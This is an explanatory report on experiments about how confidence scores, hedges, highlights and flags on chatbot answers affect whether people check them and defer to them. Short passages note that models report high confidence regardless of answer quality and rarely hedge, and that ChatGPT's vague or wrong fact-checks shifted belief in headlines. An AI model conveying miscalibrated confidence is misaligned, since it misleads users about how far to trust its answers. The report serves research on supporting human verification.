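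Microsoft's online guidance for designers uses both the car and the programming experiments as examples of setting users' expectations. *Uncertainty highlighting* covers the coloured measurements, and *Visual uncertainty highlighting* covers the highlights on code. Both pages include the same warning that such techniques can backfire, as the shaded words seem to have done in the medical experiment.

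### Trials from 2026

Mei and colleagues tested whether people make better use of confidence scores when a tool helps them decide what to check. They built U-Lens, which lists the most doubtful parts of a long answer, explains the possible problem with each and suggests a way to check it. They compared it with labels that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. Both displays used the same method for estimating uncertainty.

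The 18 participants were aged 18 to 26 and used language models regularly. Each reviewed two long answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, one with sentence labels and one with U-Lens. They had to imagine they were preparing the text for a teammate and could make only five checks per answer. On average, they used 1.75 of the five checks on statements that contained no error when they had sentence labels, compared with 0.13 when they had U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes instead of 29.

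Participants' judgements about the statements they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with sentence labels, but this difference was not significant. U-Lens clearly helped people choose what to check, but it may or may not have helped them judge those statements correctly. The experiment had no group without any marks, so it can't show whether sentence labels were better than no marks.

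Six participants worried that following the tool's suggestions interrupted their reading or narrowed their attention. One said they had not read the unmarked text very carefully. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for scoring short stretches of text, warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has passed a check, even though it can contain errors that the model repeats with confidence.

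A very small medical trial came closer to specialist work. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that flags possible hallucinations and omissions in AI-written summaries of medical texts. Three clinicians, who all co-wrote the paper, reviewed summaries with and without the system. Their own detection of missing information rose by 9.9 percentage points with it, but the increase was not statistically significant. They worked on benchmark tasks, not their own patients' records.

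Most experiments also control which errors people see. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) compares earlier studies by how the errors arose. In one of them, by Bean and colleagues, members of the public used language models as medical assistants, and the researchers did not control the models' errors. Participants received no cues about reliability, so the study can't show whether an annotator would have helped.

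The translation study is the closest of these trials to ordinary work, because professionals corrected whole documents over two weeks. But the researchers chose the texts, planted some of the errors and used a special editing program. None of the trials followed people as they used an annotator with one of today's leading chatbots and asked their own questions.

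## How do wording and layout change what users do with a warning?

Two annotators can calculate the same score but affect users differently. One might print "85% confident" under the bridge answer, while the other underlines "1938" and links to a page that gives 1940. Researchers have tested how a warning's wording, length and layout change its effect. Most measured what people believed about an answer, and only some recorded whether people checked it.

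### What "85% confident" means to readers

As noted in the first section, the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed interpreted a confidence score as the chance that the answer is right, the share of the answer that is right, the answer's faithfulness to the cited source, or a sign that the AI has already checked the answer. Someone who thinks an answer is 85% faithful to its source will worry mainly about the quality of the source.

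The tool's calculation may match none of these readings. If the tool samples repeated answers, 85% might be the share of reruns that agreed with the answer. If it uses token probabilities, 85% describes how predictable the wording was. Users can't tell from the number alone which method the tool used.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high" and "low" because percentages seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague, since nothing explained how the AI had arrived at them. Several wanted to know what a score was based on, and many wanted sources as well, so that they could judge the answer for themselves. All eight interviewees were under 30, and older users may have different preferences.

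In the survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI at least once a month, about 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 77% for legal matters and 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. Four in five had noticed at least one inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, but only 14 people always verified responses, and 39 never did.

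### Confidence labels on right and wrong answers

Warren and colleagues then tested several kinds of label on 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

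Some people saw no indicator, and some saw only source icons. The others, about 4,100 people, saw high or low confidence shown as a short text label, a chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence about how much sources agreed, accompanied by source icons. The researchers assigned high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the indicators didn't help identify which answers were right.

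People rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62, which is still above the midpoint of the scale. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it was about the same for right and wrong answers. The same people rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so an uninformative label changed their ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did.

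The form of the indicator made little difference. Initial trust was highest with text labels and lowest with percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. This small gap disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

After that, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer had been right and fell by 1.42 if it had been wrong. Across right and wrong answers together, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that people punish confident errors most, and suggest that designers make confidence indicators err on the side of caution. But people who saw high confidence also started with more trust, so part of their larger fall may have only brought them back to the others' level. A cautious indicator also flags more correct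 answers, and the experiment did not measure the harm this does.

The experiment has other limits. People looked at a static picture and had no decision to make, so their ratings show what they thought of an answer but not whether they would have checked it. Four of the six authors listed Meta, which runs its own chatbot, as an affiliation. Several of the measures, such as how likely people were to recommend the chatbot, are more useful to a chatbot company than to someone studying oversight.

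### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

A warning can also be part of the answer's wording. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with 404 people in the United States, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers that the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and attributed to a fictional "AI system A". Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web.

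One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. In a second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The rest of the text was identical, and the hedges appeared at random in right and wrong answers. A fourth group saw no AI answers and had to find the answers themselves.

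| What people saw | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges on half | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58% | 74% | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but not significantly. People who saw no AI answers did about as well as those who saw first-person hedges, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

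There is little evidence that annotators should use the first person. When Kim and colleagues directly compared first-person and impersonal hedges, they found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. The only significant difference was that people who saw first-person hedges were less interested in using the system.

The two kinds of hedge may also have worked differently. The table below divides the questions by whether the AI was right and whether its answer included a hedge.

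| People's accuracy when | No hedge on this answer | Hedge on this answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right, first-person group | 92% | 89% |
| The AI was right, impersonal group | 95% | 83% |
| The AI was wrong, first-person group | 44% | 52% |
| The AI was wrong, impersonal group | 33% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw no hedges at all were right 33% of the time. On wrong answers without a hedge, the first-person group ("I'm not sure") was right 44% of the time, but the impersonal group ("it's not clear") did no better than 33%. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made people more careful with all of them, while "it's not clear" affected only the answers that carried it. This analysis was exploratory, so the experiment would need repeating to confirm the pattern.

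The same figures show roughly how often hedged answers must be wrong for hedging to do more good than harm. Impersonal hedges lowered people's accuracy by 11.7 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong. The two effects balance when 11.7 / (11.7 + 15.2), or about 43%, of hedged answers are wrong. For first-person hedges, which lowered accuracy by 3.0 points and raised it by 8.4, the threshold is about 26%. These calculations ignore any effect on answers without a hedge and treat every mistake as equally serious. An annotator whose flags are right 17% of the time, as in the earlier example where 5% of claims were wrong, would fall below both thresholds.

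Hedges also led some people to search the web themselves. In the first-person group, 34% said they had done so when an answer had a hedge, compared with 23% when it did not. The rise in the impersonal group, from 19% to 27%, was not significant.

Just over half of the people who saw the hedges thought the system had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. People in the first-person group more often blamed the AI's limits (21% compared with 7%), while those in the impersonal group more often blamed the question or the available information. A few thought the company was protecting itself from liability. Only five of the 186 described the hedge as encouragement to check the answer.

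Later work suggests that the effect does not carry over easily to scores and colours. Villavicencio and colleagues used similar medical questions, and half of the AI's answers were again wrong, but none of their visual displays of uncertainty improved accuracy. Readers may find shading or a bar easier to ignore than the opening words of an answer. The scores may also have been less noticeable because they appeared with every answer, whereas a hedge on only half of the answers stands out. Warren and colleagues tested both labels and cautious sentences on the same answers, but they measured people's opinions of the answers rather than their decisions.

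Chatbots also hedge too rarely for their hedges to single out doubtful answers without help. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models used few hedges because they favoured helpful, decisive answers. In one of them, from 2023, models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. Models have since become better at rating their own confidence, but a company or annotator that wants hedges to fall on doubtful answers still has to supply a confidence score and a rule for turning it into words.

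### Longer explanations make answers more convincing

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* tested such a rule. In the first part of the study, 122 people saw ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, a little better than guessing. The models' own confidence, calculated from token probabilities, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78.

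In the second part, 179 other people saw explanations that varied in stated confidence and length. The model wrote that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and gave a long explanation, a short one, or none beyond the statement of confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

People adjusted their estimates to the wording, as the researchers had hoped. Longer explanations also made people think answers were more likely to be correct, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence, and the statistical analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

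Without running a new experiment, the researchers then estimated what would have happened if the wording had always matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the ratings where it happened to match. In those ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably. The researchers, most of whom worked at UC Irvine, presented this in 2025 as a way to help users gauge the accuracy of AI answers.

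Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, people were also told to choose an answer using their own knowledge and the model's response, and their accuracy did not improve when the wording matched the model's confidence. Most lacked the knowledge to find the right answer themselves. Without a way to check, a warning can help such readers judge the risk of error but not find the right answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who rejected the model's choice were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

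### How much of the answer to colour

Designers of a tool that colours text to show confidence have to decide whether to mark everything or only the doubtful parts, and whether to mark single words or longer phrases. Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues, in *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, propose and evaluate eight visual conventions for showing uncertainty in AI summaries.

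*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared six layouts in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an AI answer with errors, and a source to treat as correct. The question was about Beyoncé's films in the first experiment and about medicine or human resources in the second. The layouts came in three pairs, each with one version for phrases and one for single terms. One pair coloured everything on a scale from red to green, another coloured only the parts that scored below a cutoff, and the third added numerical scores.

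The table shows average ratings out of 7 for trust in the AI system and for how easy it was to determine the answer's accuracy.

| Layout | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease, first experiment | Ease, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
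| Every phrase scored | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Every term coloured | 3.62 | 3.34 | 4.72 | 4.23 |
| Doubtful terms coloured | 3.49 | 3.18 | 4.88 | 4.44 |
| Every term scored | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 |

When people ranked all the layouts against each other in the second experiment, they clearly preferred colour on every phrase. But this layout made checking significantly easier than no marks did in the first experiment, and not in the second. Marks on single terms helped with the Beyoncé answer, which had ten marked terms, but hindered people in the second experiment, where the answers had 17 or 39 marked terms. Numbers on every term made the longer answers significantly harder to check than no marks did. Do and colleagues recommend adjusting the size of the marked units to the length of the answer, or letting users hide the marks on accurate terms.

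Almost every layout raised trust in the AI system, even though the answer still contained the same errors. Do and colleagues see signs of better calibration, because trust rose among people who had thought the unmarked answer inaccurate and fell among those who had thought it accurate. However, only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second were in the group whose trust fell. Very high and very low ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people rate something again, so the marks may not explain the whole change.

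The researchers in these experiments set the scores themselves, knowing where the errors were. That matters most for a layout that colours everything, because an error the tool missed would appear in green, which reassures the reader. A layout that marks only doubtful phrases would leave the same error plain. But plain text is ambiguous, because it can also mean that the tool found too little information to judge the statement, as it did with Google's old colours. Participants rated how easy checking felt, but the researchers did not count the errors participants found, so the experiments cannot settle which layout works better when the scores are imperfect.

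### Underlines that prompt a closer look

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, recorded what people did with the marks. They asked 26 people who work in film, journalism, games and similar fields to develop story ideas about climate change with an AI assistant. The assistant answered from 162 research documents and supported its answers with quotations, each linked to its document by a numbered badge.

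Everyone worked for 20 minutes with a basic version and 20 minutes with a version that underlined each quotation. A green underline meant the wording closely matched the document, yellow meant a partial match, and red meant a weak one. Clicking an underlined quotation opened the document at that passage.

On average, people hovered over citations to see more 3.5 times in the basic version and 21.4 times in the underlined version. This difference may overstate the increase in checking, because 525 of the 555 hovers in the underlined version were on the underlines themselves, which the basic version didn't have. Both versions had numbered badges, which received about 90 hovers in the basic version and 30 in the underlined one. Many people may have used the underlines in place of the badges.

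Opening a source document is a better sign of checking. The average number of documents opened rose from 1.8 to 2.6, but the increase was not significant. The number of people who opened at least one rose from 11 to 17. Visits shorter than 30 seconds became significantly more common, which is consistent with people jumping to the quoted passage, comparing it and leaving. Half a minute is enough to confirm that a document contains a sentence, but often too short to learn whether the context changes its meaning.

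The colours did draw attention to doubtful quotations. Among people who used both the underlines and the badges, these received an average of 3.2 hovers each, against 0.9 for well-matched ones. The flags were also unusually accurate. The tool marked 84 of 1,340 quotations yellow or red, and Xu and colleagues reviewed all 84 and found that 79 were wrong. Of these, 37 were fabricated, 36 were misattributed and six were paraphrased.

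The tool's flags were correct 94% of the time, far more often than most annotators could expect when errors are this rare. Its task was much easier, because it only had to compare quotations with documents it already held. The researchers did not review the green quotations, so the number of missed errors is unknown. A green underline shows only that the quoted words appear in the source, not that the source is right or that the assistant used the quotation fairly.

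People trusted the underlined version more, but found checking about equally easy in both versions. The underlined version also added direct links to the quoted passages and a map of the documents, which few people used. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of colour from the effect of quicker access to the evidence.

### How U-Lens turns scores into things to check

Mei and colleagues designed U-Lens around what readers have to do after they notice a mark. They first watched 12 daily users of language models each read three long AI answers and flag whatever seemed doubtful. The readers doubted exact dates and names, vague statements, and passages crammed with detail. They tended to search the web for a name or date, ask the chatbot to explain something vague, and ignore a doubt that would take effort to resolve and did not matter much.

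U-Lens processes an answer in four steps.

1. It finds items that a reader could inspect separately. These can be terms, sentences or passages, or a relation between two parts of the text. If the bridge answer gave 1938 as the year when construction began and also as the year when the bridge opened, the two statements together could form one item.
2. It gives each item a priority score. For terms, sentences and passages, the score is 1 − *P*, where *P* is the estimated probability that outside evidence would support the item. A statistical model calculates *P* from signals that the answering model produced while writing, such as token probabilities, and from the type of item. For a relation between parts of the text, U-Lens uses a language model's confidence that the parts really are in tension.
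3. It writes a card for each item. The card describes the doubt, the reason for it and the kind of evidence that would settle it. It also recommends an action, such as searching the web, asking another model or leaving the question open, and estimates how much effort the action will take.
4. It lists the items in order of priority and hides those below a threshold that the user can change. Users can also choose short or detailed cards and state how well they know the topic.

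The researchers trained the statistical model in step 2 on 7,059 items from 150 answers. Another AI model had labelled the items using web searches, but U-Lens does not search the web when someone uses it. The evidence on its cards consists of reasons for doubt and suggestions about what to look for, so the user still has to find a document that shows whether the answer is right.

In the 18-person trial described in the previous section, participants could use each of their five checks to open a relevant Wikipedia page, ask one of two models, defer judgement or rely on their own knowledge. The comparison display's sentence labels came from the same statistical model that U-Lens used, so the two displays differed mainly in how they divided, ordered and explained the doubts. U-Lens also had some extra information because it looked for tensions within the text.

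With U-Lens, people wasted fewer checks, finished sooner and reported less mental effort (3.9 out of 7, against 5.6 without it). They also wrote better notes for the teammate who was to use the text. Two researchers rated these notes 3.6 out of 5 on average with U-Lens and 2.8 without it. But the reasons people gave for their individual judgements were not significantly better.

When people used U-Lens, about 97% of their five checks were on real errors, but they correctly judged only 72.5% of the items they checked. A good list of items therefore mostly solved the problem of where to look, but people still had trouble deciding what was true. The hit rate was high partly because the answers came from a small model and the researchers avoided answers that were nearly free of errors. With a stronger chatbot, more of the items at the top of the list would be false flags.

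People seem to have valued the explanations most. Seventeen of the 18 participants said the cards helped them see what was at issue. One complained about plain confidence labels: "what exactly are you questioning?" Another had assumed details such as a birthplace would be right until U-Lens marked them. People followed the main recommended action in 43 of 90 checks. When they chose another action, the card could still help them phrase a search or a question to a model.

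The cards also had drawbacks. Eight people found them repetitive or too full of information, and some skipped parts of them. One person, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems that U-Lens had not marked.

A browser extension could not copy U-Lens completely, because U-Lens's priority scores depend on signals that the leading commercial chatbots do not provide. The extension could still show uncertainty in the same way, using scores from sampling or web searches.

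### What to put in a flag

These experiments suggest that a flag should identify the doubtful claim, give the reason for the doubt and offer a next step. Here is how an annotator might do this for the bridge answer:

| What the annotator found | A bare flag | A more useful flag |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns gave different years | 70% confident | Opening year: 7 of 10 reruns gave 1938, 2 gave 1940 and 1 gave 1939. Look up the year. |
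| A web page contradicts the answer | Orange highlight | Opening year: a history of the bridge gives July 1940. Read the sentence. |
| No catalogue lists the cited paper | Red highlight | Hallworth and Preece, 1952: no match in three catalogues. Search for the title before citing it. |
| No page mentions the claim | Orange highlight | Riveter's name: no page found that confirms or contradicts it. Ask for a source if the name matters. |

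Naming the claim avoids one of the misreadings of "85% confident", because a flag on the opening year can't refer to a share of the whole answer. Giving the reason helps avoid others. For example, users are unlikely to think an AI has verified a date when they read that its answers conflicted. The reason also shows how strong the doubt is, since a page that contradicts a claim deserves more weight than a failed search.

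A warning should give its reason briefly. Participants in Mei and colleagues' study mainly wanted to know why the tool had flagged something, and did not want to read a long card to find out. In the UC Irvine study, longer explanations made answers more convincing without making people better at judging them. An annotator that writes a paragraph about each flag might make its false flags more convincing too, although nobody has tested this.

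The next step should take the user as little effort as possible. Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they might not open a source if they were in a hurry, and they liked designs that showed the relevant excerpt beside the answer. The short visits in the storytelling experiment fit this preference. When the annotator has no passage to show, it can at least suggest a search that would settle the question.

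Designers also have to decide how to treat unflagged text. One U-Lens participant said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence the tool had not marked. Mei and colleagues recommend that tools make clear what they have and have not checked. An annotator could do this with a line under the answer, such as "Checked 6 of 14 claims, flagged 2", and let the user see which eight it skipped.

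## Will users simply defer to the annotator?

Some users will defer to the annotator at least some of the time. People often follow automated aids even when better information is in front of them. Researchers call this automation bias and distinguish two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone acts on wrong advice from the aid, as when a user deletes the correct collapse date of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge because of a false flag. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because the aid did not point it out, as when a user who would normally have looked up the bridge's opening date copies the wrong year, 1938, because it has no flag.

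Most of the research concerns aids that watch instruments or suggest a diagnosis, whereas an annotator comments on the output of another automated system.

### An imperfect monitor in a flight simulator

The best-known demonstration is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives a fuller account. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

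Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| Average per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

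Only one person in the aided group resisted all six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. On average, the students guessed that 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the real figure was 94%. So people can follow an aid's mistakes even when they underestimate its accuracy.

In the study by Skitka and colleagues, people with the aid did better overall than people without it, although the researchers wrote the opposite in the abstract of the published paper. Their claim is true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed, where people with the aid gave about six fewer correct responses. On the other 88 events, they gave 11 more. If people had behaved the same way however accurate the aid was, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about 20% of events.

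### Faulty advice to doctors and other professionals

In 2012, Goddard and colleagues reviewed research on computer advice in medicine. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the review measured automation bias by how often clinicians abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice, and found rates of 6% to 11%. It also found that how the advice was presented and how much effort it took to check affected the number of errors (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026).

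Rosbach and colleagues found that experts using an AI aid abandoned correct judgements at a similar rate, 7%. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The experts did better overall with the AI. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

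*Augmentation or erosion?*, by Dratsch and colleagues, found a much larger effect. In this experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The results for wrong suggestions look much worse than a rate of 7% partly because they exclude cases where the suggestion was right. The initial run of correct suggestions may also have made the radiologists less careful, as an annotator might if its first few flags all turned out to be right.

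Doctors who know about AI's weaknesses are also vulnerable to its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

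People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people also made poor use of an aid that gave a verdict with an estimate of its certainty. The aid by itself would be right about 93% of the time, but people working with it did much worse than they could have, and combined its judgements with their own less efficiently than pairs of humans combined theirs.

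How much users defer to the annotator probably depends on how much work it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

### What people infer from a missing flag

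An unflagged claim is usually somewhat more likely to be true than a claim in an answer that no tool has checked. Let *p* be the share of claims that are true, *h* the share of wrong claims that the annotator flags, and *f* the share of true claims that it flags. By Bayes' rule, the share of unflagged claims that are true is

*p*(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)]

An unflagged claim is more likely to be true than the average claim whenever the annotator flags wrong claims more often than true ones. Readers trust unflagged claims too much when they overestimate the share of wrong claims the annotator flags. Suppose 80% of claims are true, and an annotator flags half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the true ones. About one in eight unflagged claims will be wrong. A reader who thinks the annotator flags 95% of wrong claims will expect only one in 73 to be wrong, and will see little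 reason to check.

In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) used a similar model to predict that warnings on some false headlines would make people believe the others more. They tested this with 5,271 Americans, who each judged 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings. The other saw the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time, on six of the false headlines.

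On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of the labelled headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. They also raised the perceived accuracy of headlines without a label, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These increases were small, but about a third as large as the drop for labelled headlines. When the researchers asked some of the people who had seen warnings what a missing label meant, 21.5% said it meant that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

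The second study used a more conspicuous warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red, on 12 of 16 false headlines. Its 1,568 participants said which headlines they would consider sharing.

| Headlines | No warnings | Warnings on some false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The warnings still did more good than harm here. From these percentages, an average person would share about 3.4 of the 16 false headlines with warnings and 4.8 without them. A stamp lowered sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, and a missing stamp raised it by 6.4. If those effects stayed the same, warnings on fewer than about a third of the false headlines would increase the total number shared. The effect of a missing stamp would probably shrink as stamps became rarer, so the break-even point may be lower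 than that.

A third group saw "TRUE" stamped on 12 of the 16 true headlines as well as "FALSE" on 12 of the false ones. A missing stamp then clearly meant nobody had checked the headline, and the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. The same team ran both studies, so other researchers need to confirm the effect, although it appeared with two different warnings and two different questions.

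The effect probably carries over in part to AI answers. People doubted the false headlines at first, so their belief had plenty of room to rise. Chatbot users already tend to believe most of an answer, so a missing flag may remove their reason to check more than it raises their belief. One person who tried U-Lens, for instance, saw no need to verify anything it had left unmarked. Readers are also more likely to assume that a tool has examined every claim in an answer than every headline from many websites, because the claims come from one source and appear in one text.

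The experiment with "TRUE" stamps suggests that annotators should mark what they have checked and found supported. But those stamps were always correct, and an annotator's green marks would sometimes be wrong.

### False alarms and the 70% threshold

After many false alarms, people respond to new ones more slowly or stop responding, a problem called alarm fatigue. Air traffic controllers in the United States had a tool named Conflict Probe that predicted up to 20 minutes ahead when aircraft would come too close. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the Federal Aviation Administration, reports that controllers generally thought the tool gave an unacceptable number of false or nuisance alerts. The agency was considering adding the alerts to a second display, and there was concern that they would distract controllers there. Annotators have the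 same problem, because most of their flags will be false when the answering model makes few errors.

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how accurate a diagnostic aid has to be to help at all. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference, with 2 or −2 for a few more extreme results. They then fitted a straight line to these scores as a function of the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Below that point, an aid was more likely to worsen performance than to improve it.

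Reliability here means the share of all cases the aid judged correctly. For an annotator, it would be flagged errors plus unflagged true claims, divided by the total number of claims.

The threshold is uncertain. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, this time measuring the size of each difference and not just whether it was significant. They estimated a threshold of 0.65, with a much wider confidence interval of 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the results. Only two of the 12 studies found that people did worse with an aid, and both came from one research group that used similar aviation tasks. Without those two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a threshold.

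Reliability is also a poor measure for annotators. If 5% of claims are wrong, a tool that never flags anything is 95% reliable. The five citation checkers in Badalova and Mayr's test had reliabilities between 40% and 69%, all below the 2007 threshold. A tool that flagged none of those references would have missed every bad one, yet its reliability would have been 68%, higher than that of four of the five checkers.

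The share of flags that are correct would be a more useful measure for someone deciding whether to install an annotator. Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable relationship between that share and how much an aid helps. The research therefore gives developers no minimum standard for flags.

### When the checker is wrong

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested a fallible AI checker on 2,159 Americans. Each person saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw no fact-checks, another saw ChatGPT 3.5's fact-checks under every headline, a third could click to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, and a fourth saw fact-checks by humans. Half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

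ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse with the true headlines, calling three true and four false, and was unsure about 13.

The researchers measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points when people had to see them and by 0.3 when they could choose whether to, and neither change was statistically significant.

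When people had to see ChatGPT's answers, the wrong and uncertain ones did significantly affect belief. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, which is the commission error that a false flag can cause. Belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. In these cases ChatGPT typically wrote that something was possible but that it had no information about it, and some readers may have taken that as mild support. An annotator that writes "could not verify" beside a claim could have the same effect.

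If a verdict of "false" counts as a flag and any other verdict as no flag, ChatGPT was right about 34 of the 40 headlines. That is a reliability of 85%, well above the 70% threshold, but its verdicts still did not help. This may be because it confirmed only three true headlines. The human fact-checks helped mostly by raising belief in true headlines, and they hardly changed belief in false ones.

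Attitudes to AI may explain part of the difference between the results for humans and ChatGPT, because the researchers told people when a fact-check came from ChatGPT but did not tell the other group that theirs came from humans. ChatGPT 3.5 is also long out of date, and a current model with web search should be able to confirm far more true headlines. The choice of model matters less for the finding that people believe wrong verdicts.

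Wrong confidence scores can be harder to notice than wrong verdicts. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people guessed which of three cities a photo showed, saw an AI system's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

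| AI's average confidence | People who noticed the miscalibration | AI advice adopted | Gain in accuracy over first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | – | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |

Most people in the two miscalibrated groups thought the AI's confidence was appropriate and trusted it about as much as people in the calibrated group did. An error of ten percentage points in either direction removed roughly 40% of the benefit. Many of the scores available to annotators are off by more than that.

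### Feedback, training and friction

Li and colleagues tested another 126 people to see whether learning how often the AI was wrong would help them. During practice, they told people whether each answer was right, then summarised the AI's performance and said whether it was overconfident or underconfident. This time, 76% of people with the underconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too low, and 74% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that it was too high. But people in both groups also lost trust in the AI's predictions, which were as accurate as before. Those with the overconfident AI followed its wrong advice less often but rejected more of its right advice, and their results did not improve.

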